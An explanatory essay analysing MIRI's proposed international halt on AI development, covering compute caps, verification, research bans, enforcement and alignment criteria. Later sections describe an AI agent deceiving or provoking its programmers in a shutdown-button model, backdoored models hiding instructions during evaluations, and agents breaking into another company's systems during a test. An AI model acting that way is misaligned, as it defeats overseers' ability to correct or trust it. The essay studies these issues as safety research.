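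At the declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow connections between groups of chips would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Tamper-proof controls built into the chips would make inspection easier, but Scher and colleagues think these are probably two to five years away.

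The research restrictions cover much better methods of training general-purpose systems, methods of training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. The ban could also cover some AI safety research.

Under the halt, people could still use existing models. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and factories could keep making chips under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted. The agency could also exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exemptions preserve much of the benefit of AI, but they also create a weak point. Officials would have to decide whether a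 very large medical model was really narrow, and the halt counts FLOP because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do.

### How the September draft differed

Two months earlier MIRI had published a first version for the book's readers, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its training limits are the same, including 10²³ FLOP for post-training. So is the limit of sixteen chips, which is twice the number that the book describes as clearly safe. The two texts differ mainly in these respects:

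| | Draft treaty, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A new agency of all member countries, with a fifteen-seat council | A council that starts with only the United States and China |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training methods | No whitelist | Whitelist for all monitored runs |
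| Restricted research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| New chips | Monitored production | Monitored production, with an optional cap on yearly output |

The later text controls training more tightly and research more loosely. A narrower research ban is easier to accept, but it may permit too much. It covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation a system needs, and a 10% efficiency gain is not dramatic. Twelve such gains, however, multiply to a threefold gain (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), about what the field achieves in a normal year.

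### Why it has to be worldwide

A country that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody else. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough estimates of how long others would need to reach the frontier of late 2025. Building a superintelligence from there could take much longer, so a pause by one country would not necessarily hasten disaster, or delay it by exactly six months. But six months is very little time for alignment research, whatever one thinks of its prospects.

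The United States and China could also put pressure on other countries, which is why Soares thought a deal between them would be enough. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of the book's supplement, estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and members could keep using both under inspection. Taiwan's disputed status makes it an awkward signatory, but Scher and colleagues note that it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they propose a similar arrangement for chips.

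### How long the cap would last

Even if every developer obeyed the cap, AI systems would keep improving, because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model each year, so how long the cap stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, gives a sense of the scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train it, or 500 times the cap. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* every year. A run at the cap would match Grok 4 after *t* years, where

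*t* = ln 500 / ln *g*

Scher and colleagues take *g* to be 3, based on a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study estimated that developers needed half as much computation to reach the same performance after about 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6, based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which includes a check for newer models that match older ones using less computation.

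Both rates come from years in which thousands of people worked on better algorithms openly and for high pay. Nobody has measured the rate under a research ban, so the values below are assumptions: 1.3 for a ban that works fairly well and 1.1 for one that works very well. The last column applies the same reasoning to sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored. Such a cluster performs about 5×10²³ FLOP in a year. A year-long run would break the rules, but no inspector would be monitoring the cluster.

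| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Years until a run at the cap matches Grok 4 | Years until sixteen H100s match it in a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Later estimate | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 3× | Estimate used in the agreement | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 1.3× | Assumed | 24 | 26 |
| 1.1× | Assumed | 65 | 72 |

Most of the time in the lower rows comes from the research ban. At a threefold yearly gain, making the cap ten times stricter would add about two years, while slowing the gain to 1.3× would add eighteen. To get eighteen years from a stricter cap instead, governments would have to lower it to roughly the computation that a single H100 performs in three seconds. A lower cap would also do nothing about clusters that nobody monitors, as the last column shows.

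The ban on algorithms research would still need the cap on training computation, because companies could keep scaling up their models without new algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms together multiply the effective computation behind AI by about ten each year. At that rate, effective computation at the frontier would grow another 500-fold in 2.7 years.

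Grok 4 is only a reference point, because nobody knows how much more computation a dangerous system would need. If it needed ten times as much as Grok 4, the cap would hold for another 1.3 years if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, 2.1 years at threefold, and almost nine years at 1.3×. However, there has already been more than a year of algorithmic progress since xAI trained Grok 4. The calculation also assumes that a developer starts from scratch. A developer who already has a stronger model could improve it with post-training, which only the 10²³ FLOP rule limits.

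The estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 3× to 60× a year across the published studies, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At 60×, a capped run would match Grok 4 in about eighteen months. Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, according to the 2024 study. A single discovery of that size would take about twenty years off the 65 in the bottom row of the table. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, because officials would get little warning.

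### Could a research ban slow progress that much?

Limits on computation alone would not make the halt last long enough. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) studied 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (Barnett co-wrote the agreement and is not the Mechanize essayist of the same surname.) It found that researchers could still have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. If that half had also delivered half of the progress, counted on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain would have become about 1.7-fold. The cap would then last eleven years instead of six in the Grok 4 example, still far short of the decades MIRI wants.

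*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives supporters of a halt a little more hope. At very small scales, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, compared with an estimate of 22,000-fold for language models over the same period. That is about 1.35× a year, close to the first assumed rate. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred-millionth of the cap, and a developer working near the cap would probably see gains much closer to 22,000-fold.

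So a great deal depends on deterrence. *Why a research ban?*, also in the book's supplement, guesses that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. The small number of experts helps. Scher and colleagues count around 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, a few hundred of whom may be critical, and 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. If the guess is right, about five of the 5,000 would carry on. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and 0.1% of ten million is ten thousand. The guess also concerns people who fear the law, so it doesn't cover researchers in a secret government project, who would have the state's support.

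In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Its constitutionality remains unsettled, since the government dropped the main test case in 1979 before it could reach the Supreme Court. Because of this precedent, Scher (2025) called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He was less confident about checking that other countries obeyed one. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in companies that used to train large models, but he described this as throwing many methods at the problem and hoping. Nuclear secrecy also had the advantage that a weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a good algorithm can be a few pages long.

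AI systems that can do AI research themselves would make the halt harder to verify. Inspectors would have to do more than track people; they would also have to find out what existing models were doing on chips that were legally running them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems were not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that every delay would make verification harder. Their agreement mainly restricts training and controls finished models much less. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so a limit on training would not have stopped them.

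### Secret projects and smaller models

Large projects would be hard to hide. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs power lines that satellites can see. A state could put a data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but by MIRI's estimate 10,000 advanced chips would need a tank truck of fuel every day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

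For now this range of detection is roughly adequate, because a secret project needs many chips. Under the agreement's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would take a year and seven months to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 1,000 would take sixteen years. But after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, 100 chips could do the work of 10,000. That gain would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled every year, and more than seventeen if it grew 1.3× a year. By slowing these gains, the research ban also keeps secret projects large enough to find.

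Small models pose the same problem, even when they are trained legally. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that developers can bring a small model close to a larger one by training it on the larger model's outputs (distillation). The agreement would still let people use the larger models, so those outputs would remain available. Its whitelist could exclude distillation from monitored runs, but it could not control runs below 10²² FLOP. *The Closing Window* points out that controls on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. MIRI's answer, in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, is to act while training still takes enormous data centres. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not help if the ban starts late or people evade it.

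Governments could also cheat before the agreement takes effect. Scher worries that the United States and China might each set some chips aside and assign a few top scientists to a secret project. Many chips are already outside official records. He and his colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The agreement gives countries 120 days to collect all covered clusters, but according to an appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years. Sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers would help find missing chips, and other members would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

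A country could also ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The November text requires the whole council to approve the inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The September draft required only a majority of fifteen members. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the two countries most able to build a superintelligence would have the most protection from inspectors.

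### Chips waiting for the ban to end

A long halt could make restarting development more dangerous. If factories went on producing AI chips for decades, the first developer to restart could go straight to a training run far larger than any before it, skipping the intermediate systems in which people might have noticed problems. To reduce this risk, the agreement's council may limit yearly AI chip production to what is needed for replacing old chips and a modest expansion. The ban on research into better chips would keep each new chip from being much faster than the last. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and give up or destroy its large clusters during that time. Scher and colleagues also suggest resuming development only through a cautious project under global monitoring.

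The limit on production is optional, however, and the chips that already exist are enough for a quick breakout. By the agreement's figures, 100,000 H100s reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in under three hours. A training run of Grok 4's size would take them about two months. A government that stopped cooperating might finish such a run before the others agreed on sanctions.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. This could force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because they think inspection can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Anyone who doubts that inspection would work has a reason to prefer dismantling, although it would cost much more and be harder to negotiate.

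### Enforcement and the risk of war

The agreement would allow members to use force. Under Article 12, a country may take *Protective Actions* when it has credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to. Unless there is no time, it must first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre. It must try to spare civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. Members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

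These rules are looser in practice than they sound. The agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so if a company repeated DeepSeek's V3 training run, another country could in principle have grounds for an attack, although the attack would have to be proportionate. The attacking country judges the evidence itself and has to justify the attack only afterwards. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, but the most likely target is a country that refused to join.

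MIRI replies that force has precedents and that making the threat clear would reduce the need to carry it out. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same supplement, mentions the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The precedent is narrow because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It gives some support to the idea that great powers could stop a weaker country, but it doesn't show what would happen if China struck an American data centre or the reverse. Scher noted two months later that nobody yet knew how effective the strikes on Iran had been. MIRI's better argument is that states frightened of superintelligence might attack one another even without an agreement, and that inspections, deadlines for answering accusations and agreed limits on force would give them alternatives to attacking.

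MIRI also expects the threat of force to be needed rarely, since a leader who understood that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including his own family, would not want one. It concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble. Yet Scher and colleagues, who want the support of people less pessimistic than MIRI, argue for the agreement by saying that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Leaders who signed for that reason would face almost the same temptation. Fear of the other members might stop them from breaking the agreement, but the halt would then depend heavily on the threat of force.

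## What would count as understanding alignment well enough?

How long the halt should last depends on what it means to understand alignment well enough, and MIRI's staff have described this differently across documents. Soares (2023) gave an early version in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. MIRI's essay *The Problem* first appeared in February 2025. Three months later, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) gave the view of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which they distinguish from the view of MIRI as a whole. The team returned to the question in the draft agreement that November.

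| Date | Source | What must be true before the halt ends | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Soares | Researchers fully understand the systems they have and can show why a more capable one would not be catastrophic | No estimate |
| February 2025 | MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligence "can be made alignable", and at minimum a scientific consensus exists that building it would not destroy humanity | Possibly several generations of researchers |
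| May 2025 | Barnett and Scher | Humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe | Years, decades or centuries |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Researchers have solved the critical alignment challenges | Potentially decades |

The November document gives the most detail. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. They write that all of this is open to debate.

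The halt could end in stages. Barnett and Scher expect governments to permit more kinds of AI work as understanding improves. They also imagine an exception for one international project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, which would develop advanced AI slowly.

These statements suggest four possible tests of whether people understand alignment well enough: agreement among experts, a theory that predicts behaviour outside the tested range, systems that people design part by part, and judges whose confidence reliably matches their success. A field could pass one and fail the others.

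### Agreement among experts

Agreement among researchers is the easiest test for an official to apply, because a survey can measure it. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, also made broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting a ban. Good evidence would be several years of surveys in which nearly all relevant researchers, including those who had once been worried, thought a superintelligence built by a particular method was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

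The field is far from such agreement. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said that year that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10% and 90%. Satisfaction with today's systems would not count as agreement. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for instance, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but raises serious concerns about later ones.

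Climate science shows how the right kind of agreement can form. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists in the early twentieth century, reached opposite conclusions about human effects on the climate because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Scientists came to agree because they had models they could check against observations. If alignment develops the same way, researchers will need a good theory before they can reach a consensus worth having, and consensus won't be a substitute for that theory.

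### A theory that predicts what nobody has tested

To get through the first critical try, developers would need a theory that holds outside the laboratory. As Soares describes it, researchers might read the AI's internal state, predict what state the AI would enter if it believed it could seize power, then create a very similar state in a simulation and watch what happened. But they would be relying on the theory to judge that the two states were similar, so the experiment could not fully confirm the theory.

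Researchers could still gather much evidence beforehand. Soares wants them to identify strange failures and exploitable weaknesses before anyone stumbles on them. A team might publish its predictions about a system before examining it, then do the same for a system built differently. A theory that kept passing such tests would deserve much more trust than one that only explained failures afterwards.

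A theory that makes many successful predictions could still be wrong where it matters. Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a thousand areas but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A test for ending the halt should therefore take unexplained anomalies seriously, even when the theory's successes vastly outnumber them. Soares adds that Newton's theory is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit. A theory of AI might likewise be good enough for a system with a limited task long before it was good enough for one allowed to act freely, so the standard depends partly on what people want the system to do.

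A reader who commented on Soares's post thought the history of flight supported the opposite conclusion. The Wright brothers found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data. By this account, they solved steering quickly once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. If alignment is similar, a cap on training could deny researchers the systems they need to learn from. That is a real drawback of the halt, but researchers would not feel it immediately, because nobody can yet explain the models that already exist.

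### Systems that people design part by part

MIRI objects that developers grow AI rather than design it, so a third test could be whether they can build it deliberately. Soares proposes two kinds of evidence: recovering the algorithms inside existing networks, and writing small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before. Outsiders could check the second kind without understanding the theory, because they could run the programs and see whether they work.

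*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress on understanding intelligence, or even its critical components, well enough to craft it. The closest they have come to a start is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, as saying in June 2024 that it would be absurd to conclude from the field's progress that extinction was no longer a concern.

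Knowing what every part of a system did would not settle whether it was safe. Soares points out that even ordinary software, which people write line by line, often keeps running because of old hacks and coincidences that nobody notices until they read the code. MIRI does not expect engineers to find a separate part that makes an AI dangerous, because the persistence that makes a system useful would also help it take over. Designers would have to know what goals the whole system would pursue.

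Research meant to end the halt safely could also help someone break it. Soares expects the inside of a language model to be a mess whose parts often interfere with one another. Anyone who untangled it well enough to control the system would also see how to make it more capable, and he thinks the capability gains would probably come first. Governments might keep the results secret to prevent misuse, but then few scientists could check them, and a consensus among those few would be weaker evidence.

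### The alchemist argument

Someone would have to judge whether a theory or design was good enough, and MIRI doubts that anyone can do this now. Chapter 11 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", discusses how the leading companies approach alignment, according to its online *Resources for Chapter 11*. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. This required changing the atomic nucleus, which nobody knew existed, so they could not see why their recipes failed or which line of work was worth pursuing. MIRI thinks alignment researchers are in a similar position and, at their present level of skill, cannot tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing.

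Soares describes what this would look like to a regulator. One company says its AI hardly ever uses bad words, and another says its tests show that its AI cannot yet deceive people. A third plans to have its AI systems solve alignment, and a fourth has arranged for its AI systems to report one another. Perhaps none of these is remotely sufficient, but then the regulator would have to keep refusing everyone without knowing what was missing, while people with money and status pressed for permission.

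MIRI therefore expects a well-funded crash programme to choose wrong answers. Whoever ran it would need the expertise to find the few people who can recognise a solution among many who have strong incentives to mislead regulators and themselves. Those few would need the authority to reject every proposal at first, if every proposal was bad. MIRI says there are not enough such people.

Money alone would not help, because a programme with poor judges needs better judges more than it needs more ideas. As an illustration, suppose researchers submit 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. The judges approve nine of those 10, but also wrongly approve one in ten of the other 990. Each of the 108 approved proposals then has about an 8% chance of working. To raise that to 90%, the judges would have to cut their wrong approvals from 99 to one. If a bigger budget attracted another 1,000 proposals and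 none of them worked, the chance would fall to about 4%. Judges can accept the delay caused by rejecting a good proposal, but not the risk of approving a bad one for a superintelligence.

The comparison with alchemy is too gloomy in one respect, because alchemists kept failing, whereas today's alignment methods work to some extent on today's systems. Some critics of the book prefer to compare the task with raising an army that will not stage a coup. Governments understand why soldiers might disobey, and many tests give moderately encouraging evidence that they will not. The hard part is knowing whether the training will hold in a real crisis. But the comparison with alchemy is also too hopeful, because a buyer could test an alchemist's gold, while nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would spare people if it had the choice.

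*Can we safely automate alignment research* describes much of the work as empirical and similar to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Some of it is conceptual, and to evaluate that, people have little to rely on except careful thought. A crash programme could probably judge experiments on existing models quite well, but extrapolating from those models to a superintelligence is conceptual work, and MIRI's argument is strongest there.

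### Judges whose confidence matches their success

The alchemist argument suggests that judges would have to show that when they are 99% sure a method works, it works about 99 times in 100. The only way to test this is to score their judgements on cases where somebody knows the answer.

Researchers can make such cases. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that a model trained with secret instructions could hide them during evaluations. Organisers could give judges some models with planted instructions and some without, and ask them to judge each one and say how sure they were. They could do the same with alignment methods that contained a deliberate flaw. Judges who were often sure and wrong would fail. A panel that passed for years, on flaws designed by people trying hard to fool it, would have earned some trust.

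The score would not automatically carry over to a superintelligence. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was an expert, but in a different kind of explosive. The planted flaws would also be limited to ones people had thought of. MIRI's leaders would rather make the judges more capable than rely only on tests like these.

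### Can consensus be the test if experts cannot judge?

*The Problem* makes scientific consensus the minimum condition for building a superintelligence, but it also says that too few people can recognise a solution. These claims seem to undermine each other, because if the second is true, experts might agree on something false, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

The word "minimum" suggests that consensus could be necessary without being sufficient, since it would be reckless to go ahead while many experts still expected disaster. Soares imagines a world in which several teams have already shown that they understand existing systems, by writing programs that previously only training could produce and by predicting weaknesses in advance. Each team has its own theory of how AI minds will work at larger scales. He thinks officials there could plausibly listen to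 the scientists' consensus and license careful experiments. He is not thrilled by the idea, but says a civilisation could perhaps survive it.

On this account, agreement among researchers becomes useful after they have shown that they deserve to be believed. The track record comes first because officials can observe a working program or a correct prediction even if they cannot follow the theory behind it. If competing teams with equally good records made different predictions about a larger system, officials would know that nobody understood it yet.

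This removes the contradiction for existing systems but only eases it for a superintelligence. Teams with excellent records could all make the same mistake beyond the range they had tested, just as nineteenth-century physicists would all have trusted Newton's laws beyond theirs. Soares would rather stop entirely and find a way around the problem, with making AI a science again as his second choice.

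None of this means that MIRI thinks alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky (2022) wrote in *AGI Ruin* that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. On this view, the solution may even be fairly simple, but people don't know which ideas work. The thought experiment leaves out the alchemists' difficulty, however, because its readers know that the textbook is genuine. If they received a hundred textbooks and only one was right, they still wouldn't know which ideas work.

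### The missing risk level and test procedure

Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but neither their paper nor the other documents give an acceptable level. Taken literally, resuming "without catastrophic risk" would require zero catastrophic risk, which no technology can offer.

For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Two hundred times less than 10% would be 0.05%. A years-long record of success could not establish a figure like that by itself. If a method passes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and 0.05% takes about 6,000. Even then, the trials would all involve systems too weak to take over, so showing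 such a low figure for superintelligence would require a theory as well as a record.

The acceptable level also depends on how secure the halt is. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. Suppose that the best available method carries a chance *R* of catastrophe and that another year of research would lower it by Δ. Suppose also that there is a chance *q* each year that a secret project gets there first, with a chance *D* of catastrophe. If reducing that danger is all that matters, waiting another year is safer when

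(1 − *q*)(*R* − Δ) + *qD* < *R*, or roughly Δ > *q*(*D* − *R*).

With *D* at 90%, *R* at 30% and *q* at 2%, research would have to lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If research stalled, going ahead would be the better choice on this calculation, even at a 30% risk of catastrophe, three times the level that Scher and colleagues reject. They could reply that governments should strengthen the halt instead, and that would be better if it were possible. But when a halt is imperfect, a fixed limit on risk can rule out going ahead even though waiting is riskier, and MIRI does not say whether the limit should still apply in that case.

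MIRI also gives no procedure for deciding when alignment is understood well enough. It does not say how many predictions a theory must get right, how large a majority makes a consensus, or which result would send researchers back to work. This is partly because the field does not know enough to write one. Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems, and that there are probably others nobody has noticed.

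The gap gives some support to Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, who call MIRI's pessimism unfalsifiable. If neither good behaviour nor anything else could show that a system was safe, no evidence would ever end the halt. MIRI's best answer is that evidence of understanding could count, even though good behaviour counts for little. Researchers could produce correct predictions, hand-built programs and judges with a good record during a halt. The charge would be much weaker if MIRI said in advance which of these would change its mind, and by how much.

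Friederich and Dung, writing in *Mind & Language*, question whether alignment is realistically achievable and whether anyone can define it clearly enough to say when it has succeeded. They criticise the "Manhattan project framing", which treats alignment as a technical problem that a determined effort could solve, because it may push society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. Their argument strengthens MIRI's case against a crash programme. But if alignment can't be clearly defined, no test could establish that it is understood well enough to end the halt.

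### Would solving alignment make superintelligence safe?

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that alignment is the wrong goal to put first. He accepts that a superintelligence might escape control. But he argues that the basic danger is the power it would confer, whether people or machines ended up using that power. His argument goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence that understands nature deeply enough to produce new medicines will also find out how to do great harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and biomedicine, and also to nuclear weapons.
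2. There may be some cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. A superintelligence would make such a technology easier to find and to use.
3. An aligned system might refuse to help, but others could build one that would not. Armed forces, open-source developers and governments disagree about what a system should refuse to do, and removing its restrictions is often cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an open model so that it was far more helpful in producing pandemic agents.
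4. Aligned superintelligences with different owners would therefore have conflicting aims, unless one organisation came to dominate everyone else.

Some people would want to use such a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, the police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, and it failed to kill more largely because it was not competent enough.

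Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make matters worse by making AI easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a product, which helped start the race towards superintelligence. He objects similarly to proposals for raising human intelligence, since more capable people would also discover dangerous technologies sooner.

MIRI has accepted part of this, since the exit conditions in its 2024 update and in the November agreement include controls on misuse. Those controls are institutional, so progress in alignment would not provide them. Scher and colleagues also warn that one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which is close to Nielsen's fear of domination by a single organisation.

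Nielsen's objection is weaker if the world has kept a halt for decades, because his argument depends on many groups being able to build or copy a superintelligence, and the halt would already have restricted the chips and research they would need. But a government that ended the halt because scientists had solved alignment might remove those restrictions just when they mattered most. The restrictions would have to outlast the halt or be replaced by something equally effective, and Nielsen does not know what that would be. He observes that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power, and that better laws and institutions prevented it. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough again. If he is right, "until superintelligence can be made alignable" is too low a bar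 for ending the halt, even for people who accept everything MIRI says about alignment.

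## Could today's researchers get there if given decades?

A halt would give researchers decades they don't have in the present race. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that this would be enough for people at today's level of ability, though some of their colleagues are more hopeful. Several lines of research that might supply the missing understanding already have track records. A theory of agents could show how to build a system that lets people correct it. Interpretability could reveal what goals a trained network is pursuing, and formal proof could guarantee that a system stays within stated limits.

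### MIRI's theory of agents

A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist anyone who tries to fix it, so a mistake on the first critical try is very hard to correct. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for an agent with no such reason. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds only corrigible agents. If developers could build one, they could still correct a mistake after the system had become powerful.

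The paper studies this in a simple model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It gets the payoff of its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Whether it gains by manipulating the programmers depends on the size of the fixed payoff. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the programmers are as likely as not to press the button. The agent could cut that chance to 10% by deceiving them, which would reduce its payoff from work by 1. If shutting down is worth 0, honest work averages 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception averages 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If shutting down is worth 20, honest work averages 15, but the agent could average 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 by giving up the same 1 unit to make a press 90% likely, perhaps by doing something alarming.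 Honest work beats both kinds of manipulation only when the two payoffs roughly match. At 10 each, it averages 10, compared with 9.1 for deceiving the programmers and 9.9 for provoking a press. The less the agent gives up by manipulating them, the more closely the payoffs have to match.

Matching the payoffs makes an agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to tamper with it, but also no reason to repair it or check that a shutdown instruction is genuine. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped found, describes the goal as an agent that wants to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, without wanting to press it or stop others from pressing it. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception would not be enough, because an agent with a motive to deceive would search for methods that the penalty's wording misses. They listed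 five requirements for a solution, knew of nothing that met all five, and left the problem "wide-open".

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had more success with a different question, which is how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it cannot yet check. An AI system that plans ahead faces this problem whenever it has to predict the result of a long computation, including its own future reasoning. A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the answer with a stock market in which each claim is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading strategy with limited losses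 can make unlimited profits against it. Suppose the claims are that various distant digits of π are sevens, which seems to be true of about one in ten. If the reasoner kept pricing these shares at 15 cents, a trader could sell every one, pay out $1 on a tenth of them, and keep about 5 cents a share. The profit would be about $50 after a thousand shares and would keep growing. A logical inductor cannot make this mistake forever, so its price must settle near 10 cents. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets this standard, and shows that it also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference.

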